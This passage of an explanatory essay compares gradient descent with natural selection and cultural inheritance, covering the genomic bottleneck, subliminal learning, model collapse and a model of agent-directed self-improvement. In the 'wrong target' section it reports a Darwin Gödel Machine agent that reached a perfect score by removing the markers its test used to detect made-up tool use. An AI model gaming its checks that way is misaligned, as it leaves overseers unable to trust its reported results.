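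These experiments all start with models that gradient descent has already trained on large amounts of text. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) finds that this first phase of training requires large populations. The success of small populations in later training therefore shows that the computation a search needs doesn't depend on the number of parameters alone. It doesn't show that random variation could efficiently replace gradient descent throughout training.

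Evolution strategies also have an advantage over natural selection. If all the offspring are less fit than their parent, the software can return to the parent and take a much shorter step, using information from every failed offspring. In a wild population, the next generation would have to descend from the less fit offspring.

### How much a generation can learn

*Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation* (2015) describes natural selection as "an algorithm for accumulating information". Because selection has the same form as Bayesian updating, the information gained in one generation can be measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a question with two equally likely answers. If a fraction s of the offspring survive, and the survivors breed equally, no type's share can grow by more than a factor of 1/s. This sets a limit:

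maximum information per generation = log₂(1/s) bits

The limit is 1 bit if half the offspring survive and 3 bits if one in eight survives. The actual gain is smaller because many deaths are accidents unrelated to genes.

Training data can also be measured in bits. If a language model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the word that actually comes next, that word carries about 10 bits of information. A population could gain that much in one generation only if about 999 in every 1,000 offspring died and all those deaths depended on genes. Training text contains many such words, although a model retains only part of their information. When a model is trained on puzzles marked right or wrong, each answer supplies at most 1 bit on average, so gradient-based methods have less of an advantage.

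The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane derived a different limit in 1957 by counting the deaths needed for one gene variant to replace another. He estimated that this total is often about 30 times the number of organisms in a generation. If these deaths make up a tenth of each generation, one replacement takes about 300 generations, or 7,500 years in humans.

Later critics pointed out that many replacements can proceed at once, because one death can remove several inferior variants. Suppose a genome has 10,000 sites, each with a good and a bad variant that are equally common. If only the half of the population with the most good variants breeds, and sex reshuffles the genes freely, the average number of good variants rises from 5,000 to about 5,040 in one generation. By the formula above, the population gains at most 1 bit, but this gain is spread across all the sites, so the frequency of the good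 variant at each site rises only from 50% to about 50.4%.

Selection also slows as variation runs out. Frank shows that the proportional gain in average fitness from one round of selection equals the variance in relative fitness. For the types A and B above, the gain is about 0.01% per generation when A makes up 1% of the population and 0.23% when it makes up half. It then falls towards zero as A replaces B.

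### What the likeness implies about speed

The mathematical similarity supports the idea that small improvements can build up complex abilities in networks as well as in organisms. It also weakens the objection that evolutionary analogies fail simply because training uses calculus and evolution uses mutation, since small mutations can, on average, follow the same path as a gradient.

However, these equations don't specify how long a step takes. If a training step takes ten seconds, about 79 million fit into a 25-year human generation. Training would then be far faster even if each step gained no more information than a generation does. Engineers can also keep the objective fixed, so they lose less progress to reversals. Evolution's slow pace is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a training run can improve a model.

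The similarity between gradient descent and selection also does not support a forecast that progress will suddenly accelerate. Soares's argument concerns a second learner that arises inside the model and outpaces training, and the equations for selection and gradient descent do not imply that such a learner will appear. Erden and Faltings point out that the standard twentieth-century theory of evolution, which they compare to current machine learning, gives no inherent reason to expect organisms to change faster and faster. If training resembles selection in this respect, acceleration would need another cause, such as a change in how much each new AI system inherits from earlier ones.

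## What is passed on: genes, culture, model weights and training data

Evolution, human culture and AI development differ in how much one generation receives from the last. An animal gets a genome, and a child also gets years of teaching. A new AI model may get little more than a training recipe, or it may get every parameter of an older model. Each generation can build only on what it receives, so these differences affect how fast successive generations can improve.

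### Genes and the wiring of the brain

The human genome has about three billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, which takes two bits to record, so the genome holds at most six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compared its capacity with the size of a complete list of the brain's connections. A brain has about 10^11 neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, and it takes 37 bits to identify the neuron at the other end of a connection:

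list of connections = 10^11 × 1,000 × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10^15 bits

This is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, and the genome also has to specify the rest of the body. Zador calls the mismatch the "genomic bottleneck". He concludes that the genome contains rules for wiring a brain rather than a list of its connections. The rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours", for instance, describes a grid of any size. Wiring rules can still produce specific skills. Deer mice dig burrows in the style of their own species even when raised by foster mothers of another species.

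Zador suspects the bottleneck is useful because it favours rules that work in many situations. Genomes can be larger, since one lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours.

*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea with two artificial networks. The "brain" had about 600,000 parameters and learned to recognise handwritten digits. The "genome" had about 2,000 parameters. Given the labels of any two neurons in the brain, it produced the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the brain briefly, trained the genome to reproduce the brain's connections, built a new brain from the genome, and repeated the cycle.

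The final brains recognised 94% of digits before any training of their own, compared with 10% for random guessing and 98% for a fully trained network. With a genome 1,038 times smaller than the brain, they still recognised 79%. On colour photographs of ten kinds of object, a 92-fold compression gave 76% accuracy, compared with 89% after full training. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, a 2026 study, also found that networks built this way performed as well as directly trained ones on two other tasks, although their connections followed much simpler patterns.

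These compressions are far smaller than the 600,000-fold compression a human brain would need. The inherited ability also didn't make the networks learn faster; they followed the same learning curve as a random network, but started further along it. Shuvaev and colleagues had hoped that the bottleneck would retain general knowledge about images. A genome trained on digits slightly slowed the learning of clothing pictures, but one trained on photographs helped with house numbers. For the first two layers of that network, it helped more than copying the original connections directly. These results give some support to Zador's suggestion that a narrow channel can select what is generally useful, at least in small networks.

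### What a learner can get from words

Culture also has a bottleneck, because a teacher cannot copy connections from one brain to another. The learner has to rebuild the skill from words and demonstrations. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day from birth to the age of 20 would read about 880 million words. At 10 bits of information per word, which is a generous estimate, that is 1.1 gigabytes, only slightly more than the genome holds. Reading out a list of one brain's connections at the same rate would take more than eight million years.

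People also learn by watching and practising, not just from words, and they forget most of what they read. Culture has an advantage over genes because a learner can receive recent discoveries from thousands of people, but every learner has to start again. If a surgeon trains for 15 years, her successor needs roughly as long, however good the textbooks are.

### Copying a trained model

An AI developer can copy a trained model without repeating the training. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up 350 gigabytes. A connection that carries 10 gigabits a second can transfer them in under five minutes, and the copy can immediately do everything the original could. The closest thing in biology is a clone, which inherits the original's genes but nothing the original learned.

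Parameters can also serve as the starting point for further training. AI researchers call this transfer learning when the new task differs from the old one, and fine-tuning when they adapt a general model to a narrower purpose. Zador points out that transfer learning usually passes on all or a large fraction of a network's connections, which is far more information than a genome could carry.

Inheriting parameters also has drawbacks. The new model has to keep most of the old one's design, and it starts with the old one's errors as well as its skills. Further training can destroy earlier abilities, though developers can reduce the damage by mixing old examples with the new ones. Erden and Faltings note that the success of this method suggests the network had room for both the old and new tasks. But a system that learned this way for years would need to store and revisit a growing collection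 of examples.

### What a model trained from scratch inherits

A model that starts from random parameters inherits its predecessor's code, data and engineering lessons, but none of its trained weights. In biology, too, a short set of rules specifies how to build a learner. But those rules also wire innate skills into an animal, and an untrained network has none. Zador therefore compares training to evolution and lifetime learning combined, and suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name for it as "supervised learning".

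Text that an older model has written or rewritten can help train a new one, but the benefit depends on the kind of text and how much of it is used. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on different mixtures of web pages and generated text. When a third of the training text was web pages rewritten by another model, the new models reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than on ordinary web pages alone, at least with large amounts of data. Training only on rewritten pages gave no such advantage, and training only on textbook-style material that a model had composed from keywords gave worse results than training on web pages.

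In the experiment, larger models did not necessarily write better training text than one with about 8 billion parameters. If that holds more widely, a more capable parent model does not always produce a more capable child by writing its training text. The gain seems to come from presenting human knowledge more clearly, and that knowledge still had to come from the human-written pages.

### The family trees of two million models

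Many developers publish their models' parameters, and others adapt them. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces which models were adapted from which among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public collection. One family began with IBM's language model Granite 3.1. Of its 18 direct descendants, five were fine-tuned and the rest were compressed versions. Only two of the 18 had descendants of their own, but the family grew to 147 models over five generations.

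The researchers treated each model's published description, such as its licence, languages and intended task, as a kind of DNA. Related models had more similar descriptions than randomly paired models, but the descriptions changed quickly. The licence differed between parent and child in about 15% of 320,065 pairs, and the task differed in 23% of the pairs they could compare.

Siblings also resembled one another more than they resembled their parent, which random mutation would not produce. If each child independently kept a trait 85% of the time, a parent and child would match in 85% of cases, but two siblings would both keep the trait in only about 72%. This suggests that developers tend to make the same changes. For example, several developers might each adapt a multilingual model for English. Licences also drifted from restrictive terms to permissive ones, even where the original terms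 may have forbidden the change.

This is strong evidence of directed variation, which is one reason Boudry and Friederich consider AI development less Darwinian than biological evolution. It is not evidence of improvement, because Laufer and colleagues compared descriptions, not parameters or abilities, and a change of licence does not affect what a model can do.

Documentation got worse as models were passed along. A parent model's documentation page was on average about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derived models had pages marked as automatically generated. Parameters can therefore be copied perfectly while the explanation of how they were produced becomes less complete. A developer without that explanation can use the model but may find it harder to repeat or extend the work.

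### Combining two models

Developers can also merge models, usually by combining their parameters. Suppose a parameter is 0.50 in the original model, 0.56 in a version trained on mathematics, and 0.47 in one trained on law. Adding both changes to the original gives 0.53. If the changes do not interfere much across billions of parameters, the merged model may be good at both subjects without further training.

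Merging two models by averaging their weights usually requires them to share a recent ancestor. Networks that began from different random values may use different neurons for the same job, in which case averaging them produces nonsense. Laufer and colleagues compare merging to sexual reproduction, which can bring together useful mutations from separate lines. They found merging much rarer than other ways of deriving a model and left it out of their analysis of inheritance. People with different expertise can teach each other but cannot combine their brains this way.

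### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model trained on another model's output may acquire traits the developer never meant to pass on. Alex Cloud and colleagues called this "subliminal learning" in 2025. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write number sequences. A "student" model trained on those sequences also came to prefer owls, although the numbers had no apparent connection with birds.

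van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated and extended the experiment. Each teacher wrote 30,000 completions, and the researchers removed unsuitable ones and trained a student on 10,000 of the rest. A control student trained on numbers from a model without the trait. In the most striking case, the control named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in 0.06% of answers, and the student of a Trump-loving teacher did so in 78%. Other results were much weaker. Chess moves transmitted preferences less well than numbers did, and one of the three models tested, Ministral, showed almost no effect. Some students even became less likely to name their teacher's favourite animal.

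The leading explanation is shared ancestry. If the teacher and the student began with the same parameters, a training step that makes the student's outputs more like the teacher's tends to move its parameters towards the teacher's as well. The movement can then change answers on unrelated subjects. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this with small models whose histories differed in known ways. They counted the students that showed a stronger preference than every control, and measured how much stronger it was than in the matching control:

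| Relation between teacher and student | Students above every control | Typical increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

Shared starting parameters are therefore not essential, but transfer between unrelated models is usually slight. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (another 2026 study) also found transfer much weaker across models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* found none between two unrelated models. The student of a dog-loving teacher named dogs in 5.2% of answers, down from 10.1% before training.

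Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that the effect is a reliable channel of inheritance. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small addition to its parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with additions of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the student's instructions. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when its instructions matched those used in training, but in only 12.9% when it had none. But Tang and colleagues obtained the effect while training all the parameters of a small model, so LoRA cannot be the whole explanation.

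A trait would have to survive several rounds of distillation to matter in the long run. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, a 2026 review, lists whether traits can do this as a question for future research. If they can, a laboratory that trains each model on its predecessor's output may accumulate quirks that nobody selected, and its own models will be more exposed to them than a competitor's.

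### Model collapse

Repeated training on generated text can also destroy knowledge. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this "model collapse" in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Rare material disappears first, and later the outputs become less varied until they have little in common with the original data.

Chance alone can cause the first stage. Suppose that one sentence in 10,000 mentions a certain rare disease. A perfect model learns this frequency and writes 10,000 sentences to train its successor. The probability that none of them mentions the disease is:

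(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%

If that happens, the successor gets no information about the disease and cannot pass any on to the next model. After ten generations, the chance that this information has been lost is about 84%. Biologists call the same effect genetic drift, in which a small population loses rare gene variants that make no difference to survival. Real models also introduce errors of their own.

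Shumailov and colleagues tested a small language model over several generations by measuring its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better. When each generation trained only on the previous one's text, perplexity rose from 20 to 28. When the researchers kept a random tenth of the original text in each round, performance deteriorated only slightly.

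*SynthSentry* (2026) summarises the two main remedies that later research has identified. Developers can keep the human text and add generated text to it, so that rare facts remain available to every generation of models. They can also check the generated text, for instance by running generated code or comparing an answer with a known solution, and train only on what passes. In evolutionary terms, collapse is inheritance with errors but no selection, and checking restores selection. Both remedies depend on developers knowing something about their data, and a company that collects web pages may not know which ones a model wrote.

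It is still unclear how much human text is enough. One theoretical result, cited in *Context Collapse* (2026), is that a model can stop improving as its training set grows even if only 0.1% of the data is generated. Kang and colleagues' experiments look much more favourable. Mixtures with a third or even two thirds of rewritten pages worked well, though some textbook-style mixtures showed signs of collapse. But they studied only one round of training, and collapse builds up over many. Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) argue in *Preventing Model Collapse* that earlier estimates of the minimum share of human data can be uninformative for systems as complex as language models, because they used an unsuitable measure of the distance between probability distributions.

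### Language models as a cultural technology

In a 2025 article in *Science*, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that large models are best understood as a cultural and social technology, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, and not as intelligent agents. On this view, a language model gives people a new way to use what others have learned, which makes it part of how people pass on culture rather than a new kind of learner that receives it.

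If this view is right, AI's role in human progress could resemble that of printing, which helped people discover things faster but made no discoveries itself. AI could speed up research without starting a separate process of improvement. Model collapse fits this view quite well, because a model trained only on model-generated text gradually loses information that came from people.

The main reply is that some AI systems have found things no person taught them. AlphaZero improved at chess without human games to imitate. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses language models to suggest changes to programs and automatic tests to choose among them. In 2025 the company reported that AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply certain 4-by-4 matrices using 48 multiplications, where a method from 1969 needed 49.

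Farrell and his co-authors could answer that the language model in such a system still supplies recombined human knowledge, and that people wrote the tests that determine what is worth keeping. That is a fair description of AlphaEvolve, but by giving this answer they would concede much of what matters for how fast AI can improve. If a system that transmits culture can also add to it with the help of a reliable test, the next model can learn from the additions. The remaining dispute would be about how many fields have such tests and whether AI systems can do without people to write them.

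### Faster copying and faster improvement

In Henrich's model of cultural skill, copying errors cause both losses and rare gains, so perfect copying would leave the average skill unchanged. A population of identical models would never lose a skill in the way the Tasmanians may have, but it would gain one only if someone changed a model or its training.

Running more copies of a model can lead to a better model if someone can recognise successes. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. A thousand copies, each trying once, have a 63% chance of producing at least one solution. If a program can check the answers, developers can add the correct one to the training data, and the next model may solve such problems routinely. Without a check, developers can't tell a correct answer from the hundreds of wrong ones. Running more copies also doesn't help if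 the model lacks an idea that the problem requires, because its chance of success on each attempt is then zero.

Identical parameters have another use that directly helps models improve. During training, developers run many copies of a model on different examples, work out how each copy's examples would change the parameters, and apply the average change to all of them. Every copy therefore benefits from the examples the others processed. By contrast, a thousand students who read different books would need years to explain them to one another. This pooling normally stops when training ends.

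Inheriting another model's parameters helps most when the developer has few resources. A small company can start from a public model that cost millions of dollars to train, which greatly increases the number of people who can try new ideas. A leading laboratory saves little because each new model uses several times as much computation as the last. It might also have to give up a better design to reuse old parameters.

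Generated text lies between these cases. Rewriting web pages made training more efficient in Kang and colleagues' experiments, but rewriting the same pages again would probably help much less. Text containing new, checked results has no such obvious limit, because each model can start from discoveries its predecessor did not have.

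## How much speed inherited learning and deliberate search add: a worked model

Inheriting what earlier systems learned should speed up improvement, and so should searching for improvements on purpose. In their 1990 essay *Artificial Life*, the physicist Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin gave both as reasons to expect artificial organisms to evolve extremely fast. They compared such organisms to a giraffe that realises its offspring would benefit from longer necks and edits their genes. They expected people to redesign the organisms at first, as engineers revise a car's blueprints, and the organisms to take over later. They thought the acceleration would be comparable to the one that culture brought, but did not estimate how much would come from inheritance and how much from design.

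*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, preprint, November 2026) puts this argument into equations. In its Darwinian model, only selection changes the population. In its Lamarckian model, offspring also inherit what their parents learned. In its agent-directed model, a system also generates and tests variants of itself and decides how many to try. Lo and Zhao disclose that they got several of the derivations from ChatGPT and Claude and then reviewed them.

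### A population whose environment changes

Suppose a plant's seeds sprout either early or late, and each year only one timing works, the same one for every seed. Seeds with the right timing all leave the same number of offspring, and the others leave none. Early sprouting works with probability p. Even if p is high, a lineage whose seeds all sprouted early would die out in the first year that favoured late sprouting. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if the fraction f of its seeds that sprout early equals p.

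Growth regret is what a lineage loses by having any other f:

growth regret = p × ln(p/f) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

It measures the shortfall in expected growth per generation on a logarithmic scale. The same formula gives the losses of a gambler who bets according to the wrong probabilities.

Now suppose that p has long been 0.2 and changes permanently to 0.8. A lineage whose behaviour is still 0.2 has a regret of:

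Δ = 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.8) ≈ 0.83

After a typical generation, it is only 44% as large as it would have been with the best behaviour, because e^−0.83 is about 0.44.

Lo and Zhao start with two lineages. When the environment changes, the adapted lineage happens to have the new best behaviour, 0.8, while the maladapted lineage still has 0.2. The population's regret depends on the average behaviour across both. The adaptation rate is how fast this regret shrinks in the long run. At a rate of 1, regret in each generation is about 37% of what it was in the previous one.

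### The three rates

Under Darwinian evolution, neither lineage changes its behaviour. When early sprouting works, 80% of the adapted lineage's seeds survive and 20% of the other's, so the ratio of adapted to maladapted plants quadruples. When late sprouting works, the ratio falls to a quarter. Early sprouting works in 80% of years, so the ratio gains a net 0.6 quadruplings per generation on average. On the logarithmic scale, this average gain is Δ.

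Darwinian rate = 2Δ ≈ 1.66

The factor of two arises because, near the best behaviour, regret is roughly proportional to the square of the remaining gap, so halving the gap cuts regret to about a quarter.

Under Lamarckian evolution, the maladapted lineage also learns. In each generation it closes a fraction λ of the gap between its behaviour and the best one, and passes on the result. If λ is 0.5, its behaviour goes from 0.2 to 0.5, then 0.65, then 0.725.

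Lamarckian rate = −2 ln(1 − λ) ≈ 1.39

This is slower than the Darwinian rate. Inherited learning is faster than selection only if λ exceeds 1 − e^−Δ, which is about 0.565 here. For a smaller change, from 0.4 to 0.6, the threshold would be 0.078, because selection is weaker when the two lineages differ less. So Lo and Zhao's ranking, in which agent-directed evolution is fastest and Darwinian slowest, holds only when learning is effective enough for the size of the change.

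Under agent-directed evolution, the maladapted lineage first generates n variants of its behaviour. Each variant closes a random share of the gap, between zero and a maximum, ρ, that depends on the problem. An external evaluator identifies the best variant, which then learns as before.

agent-directed rate = Lamarckian rate + 2G

On the easiest problems ρ is 1, so a single variant can come arbitrarily close to the best behaviour, and G is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. With three variants, G is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83, and the rate is 5.05. On harder problems the benefit of search is limited. If ρ is 0.1, search adds at most 0.21 to the rate, however many variants the system tries.

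### The delay when the adapted type is rare

Under selection alone, a population adapts only as the adapted lineage spreads. If that lineage starts as one plant in a million, its ratio to the rest must quadruple ten times before it makes up half the population, which takes about 17 generations at 0.6 quadruplings per generation. Lo and Zhao call this delay the "seed penalty", and it grows without limit as the adapted type becomes rarer. Lamarckian and agent-directed evolution avoid this delay because the maladapted lineage can improve itself.

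The table gives the long-run rates for this example and the average number of generations until regret falls to 1% of its starting value.

| | Long-run rate | Regret left by a typical generation, in the long run | Generations to reach 1%, starting from one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 1.66 | 19% | 20 |
| Lamarckian, λ = 0.5 | 1.39 | 25% | 4 |
| Agent-directed, λ = 0.5, three variants, ρ = 1 | 5.05 | 0.6% | 1.6 |

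Lamarckian evolution reaches a useful level much sooner than Darwinian evolution, despite its lower long-run rate. The Darwinian population would catch up after about 100 generations, by which time both regrets would be negligible, around 10^−60. The time to reach a useful level is therefore a better guide than the long-run rate. Lo and Zhao also simulated a smaller change, from 0.4 to 0.6, with one in 10,000 adapted at the start, λ at 0.1 and ρ at 0.5. Reaching 1% took about 145 generations with selection alone, 22 with inherited learning, and 6.2 when the system also generated one variant per generation.

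### Why one variant helps so much

The last of those figures is surprising, because with only one variant the evaluator has nothing to choose between. A single variant still helps because Lo and Zhao assume that every variant moves in the right direction. In the plant example, one variant raises the rate from 1.39 to 3.39, and choosing the best of three raises it only to 5.05. More than half of the benefit the model attributes to search therefore comes from this assumption.

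Real changes often do harm. In the experiments with evolution strategies, all 30 altered copies of a language model often scored worse than the original. Suppose only one variant in 100 moves in the right direction, and the system keeps its old behaviour if none do. Three variants per generation then add only 0.06 to the rate instead of 3.67, and the system would need about 300 variants per generation to regain most of the benefit. A designer with a good theory of the problem would need far fewer, so the worked model's third mechanism fits deliberate design better than blind trial.

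The evaluator also matters a lot when most variants are harmful. If it chose at random among three helpful variants, the rate would still be 3.39, but if most of the variants were harmful, searching this way could cancel out what the system learned.

### Generations and time

The rates are per generation, not per hour, so a Darwinian population with short generations could adapt sooner than an agent-directed one with long generations. Testing variants can also lengthen a generation. Lo and Zhao point out that this depends on whether the system tests them all at once or one after another. The table shows their formula applied to the plant example with ρ = 1, assuming each test takes as long as the learning step.

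| Variants | Rate per generation | Rate per unit of time if tests run one after another |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 3.39 | 1.69 |
| 2 | 4.39 | 1.46 |
| 3 | 5.05 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 7.24 | 0.66 |

Testing one variant is now the best choice, and testing three is slower than learning alone. If each test took a twentieth as long as learning, testing eight would be best.

A developer who can run all the tests at once loses no time by adding more, but still has to pay for them. Lo and Zhao's example is OpenAI, which says it ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Even on the easiest kind of problem in the model, the increase in the rate from 10,000 variants would be only about five times the increase from three.

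### A fairer test of Darwinian evolution

The Darwinian population in the model has unusually few ways to adapt because Lo and Zhao leave out mutation. If no individual has the right behaviour at the start, the population can never adapt. In a large population, a mutation that produced the adapted type once in every million births would limit the delay to roughly the 17 generations calculated above.

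The Darwinian population also doesn't learn, whereas many real animals do. Learning can speed up evolution even if offspring inherit none of it. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) demonstrated it with simulated organisms that had 20 genes. Each gene switched one connection in a small neural network on or off, or left it for the organism to set by trial and error. Only one of the roughly one million possible networks was useful.

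Without learning, the simulated evolution never found that network, because being nearly right brought no advantage. With learning, an organism whose genes set ten connections correctly and leave ten open has only 1,024 possibilities to try, and 1,000 random guesses have about a 62% chance of finding the right one. Organisms with partly correct genes therefore left more offspring, and selection could build on those genes. Hinton and Nowlan compare this to searching for a needle in a haystack when someone tells you that you are getting close.

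Learning also takes time and energy. *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution* gives the example of an animal that is slow to learn to walk and is therefore more likely to die. Selection then favours genes that speed up this learning. Over many generations, a skill that animals once had to learn can become instinctive. This looks like Lamarckian inheritance, but it results entirely from selection among genes.

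In their comparison, Lo and Zhao therefore credit inheritance with some of the benefit that learning could bring by itself. It is hard to say how much, because Hinton and Nowlan deliberately chose an extreme problem. The Baldwin effect matters little where evolution can already improve by small steps, and it requires an organism that can recognise when it has succeeded.

Hinton and Nowlan also explain why true Lamarckian inheritance would be difficult for organisms. A parent's body would have to convert a learned skill into the genetic changes that would produce it, which requires reversing the path from genes through development to behaviour, and that is very hard. An AI model avoids this difficulty because a developer can copy the parameters that hold what the model learned.

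### Costly learning and repeated change

In Lo and Zhao's comparison of rates, learning uses no resources. Thomsen and Rasmussen (2023), in *Dynamics of Darwinian versus Baldwinian versus Lamarckian evolution*, simulated agents that had to gather resources before they could reproduce, and varied how much learning used up. Lamarckian agents improved fastest when learning used few resources, and Darwinian agents when it used many. Agents that learned without passing on the results usually fell in between. When the environment changed slowly, Darwinian agents did best because the others kept using resources for learning that they rarely needed.

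Lo and Zhao also assume that the environment changes once and then stays the same, so what a parent learns is always useful to its offspring. Suppose instead that the best behaviour switches between 0.2 and 0.8 every generation, so offspring always inherit what their parents learned just before a switch. With λ at 0.5, the lineage's behaviour ends up at 0.4 when the best is 0.8, and at 0.6 when the best is 0.2. Its regret is 0.33 in every generation, compared with 0.19 for a lineage that stayed at 0.5 and learned nothing.

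de Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen (2026), in *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments*, tested when this happens, using simulated soft robots whose bodies evolved. Each robot had 50 attempts to learn to control its body. In the Lamarckian version, offspring started with controls their parent had learned. In the Darwinian version, they started from a mutated copy of the controls their parent was born with. Lamarckian inheritance did worse only when the changes required conflicting behaviour and the robots could not predict them, as when the goal switched sides every generation. After the researchers added a sensor that showed the goal's direction, Lamarckian inheritance became beneficial again. A robot could then inherit a rule for responding to the sensor instead of a habit of moving one way.

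For AI, this suggests that general methods are safer to pass on than habits that suit one task. A developer can also keep old versions of a model and return to one if conditions change back, which the robots in the experiment could not do.

### Fast progress towards the wrong target

Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator that rewards the wrong behaviour. Suppose the best behaviour is 0.8, but the evaluator and the learning process are both set to target 0.95. With λ at 0.5 and no variants, the lineage's behaviour goes from 0.2 to 0.58, 0.76 and 0.86, and continues towards 0.95. Its regret falls from 0.83 to 0.004 in two generations, then rises towards 0.14. Its score improves throughout, so anyone who saw only the score would not know when to stop.

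Search gives people less time to notice the mistake. With three variants per generation and ρ at 1, the lineage has a 78% chance of passing 0.8 in the first generation. Lo and Zhao prove that a system approaches a wrong target as fast as it would approach the right one, and that more variants speed this up without reducing the final error. They cite an agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine that got a perfect score by removing the markers its test used to detect made-up tool use.

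Natural selection eventually corrects the population in their model, because the adapted lineage still leaves more offspring, whatever the evaluator rewards. But its advantage is now so small that, starting from one in a million, it would need nearly 100 generations to make up half the population. AI development has a similar safeguard only if systems with the right behaviour remain in use and their real results affect which systems people copy.

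### What developers would have to measure

Lo and Zhao illustrate their model with simulations and do not estimate its parameters for any real AI system. To do that, developers would need to measure:

1. the gap between a system's performance and the best possible performance, using tests that played no part in improving it;
2. the share of this gap that one round of inherited learning closes (λ);
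3. how often a variant helps, how much the best ones help, and whether variants from the same model tend to make the same mistakes;
4. how often the evaluator chooses the variant that is really best;
5. the time and money that each round takes.

The first may be the hardest, because nobody knows the best possible performance in fields such as scientific research. The model's measure of regret may also be unsuitable for many AI systems. A mixture of behaviours is best for the plants because they all face the same weather. If each seed had its own independent chance of success, sprouting early would be best for all of them when p is 0.8. Copies of a model that work on unrelated tasks are more like these independent seeds.

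Developers could estimate λ by recording several rounds of improvement without search. Suppose the best possible error rate on a test is zero, and successive versions of a system get 40%, 30%, 22.5% and 16.9% of questions wrong. Each round closes a quarter of the remaining gap, as the model assumes, but the gains shrink from 10 percentage points to 7.5 and then 5.6. If later versions closed a growing share of the gap, the system would be getting better at improving itself. Lo and Zhao's equations rule this out because they keep λ, ρ and the number of variants constant across generations.

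## Whether AI systems now build on their own discoveries, and how fast

Real AI systems may get better at improving themselves, which Lo and Zhao's equations rule out. Byrnes's three conditions (generating ideas, selecting the good ones and accumulating them) help show how close current systems come to this. Language models already generate many ideas, so the doubts are about whether they can select the good ones and accumulate them.

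### Judging ideas with and without outside evidence

*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* separates two ways of selecting ideas. One relies on new evidence from outside, such as the result of an experiment. The other relies on what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with what people already know. Natural selection uses only outside evidence, because nothing assesses a mutation before it appears in an organism. Most research combines the two, but mathematicians relied almost entirely on discernment for most of history because they had no software to check their proofs.

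Byrnes and Pope disagree about which of these limits progress. Pope expects an AI's abilities to broaden only as its data does. If so, one could judge how far an AI had gone beyond human knowledge by counting its experiments and training runs. Byrnes calls this "complete nonsense", because researchers need understanding to decide which experiments are worth doing and what the results mean. Evolution can do without that understanding only because it runs an enormous number of trials. Among scientists, some make far more lasting progress per measurement than others. In his own field, neuroscience, Byrnes often finds that the evidence he needs is already in published papers that nobody has analysed well.

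A sceptic might argue that discernment cannot be worth much, because moral philosophy, economics and military strategy have few outside tests and have made little progress in fifty years. Byrnes sees some truth in this but thinks it far too strong. Mathematics is the best counterexample, though an unusually favourable one, because a mathematician can check an argument line by line. If the sceptic is mostly right, AI systems will advance quickly on their own only in fields where something outside them can test their ideas.

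Pope requires a system to be better at telling its good outputs from its bad ones than at producing good ones. Systems can easily meet this requirement in mathematics and programming, where software can check the results, but philosophical claims may never be testable. Mowshowitz thinks the requirement is slightly too strict and that a system needs only some ability to tell good outputs from bad.

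A simple calculation partly supports him. Suppose that 20% of a model's answers are right, and that a judge accepts 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. From every 100 answers, the judge accepts 16 right and 24 wrong, so 40% of the accepted answers are right. If the next model reproduces this mixture and the judge's mistakes are random, a second round raises the share to 64% and a third to 83%. But if the judge always accepts the same kinds of wrong answer, the second round removes none of them and the share stays at 40%. A proof checker avoids both random and consistent mistakes. A model that judges strategies or philosophical arguments probably makes consistent mistakes, and it will pass them on to the next model unless its judgement also improves, as people's does with practice.

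Developers hope that training on checkable problems will also improve a model's work in other areas. Byrnes says that models such as o1 did get better at new scientific and mathematical problems, but he had heard that they got no better at poetry, and perhaps slightly worse. He accepts that such models have some discernment, since they often notice their own mistakes while reasoning, but he found that they lacked a way to make the corrections last. A scientific community does this by removing a refuted idea from its textbooks, so that the next generation learns from the corrected version.

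### Systems that rewrite programs and agents

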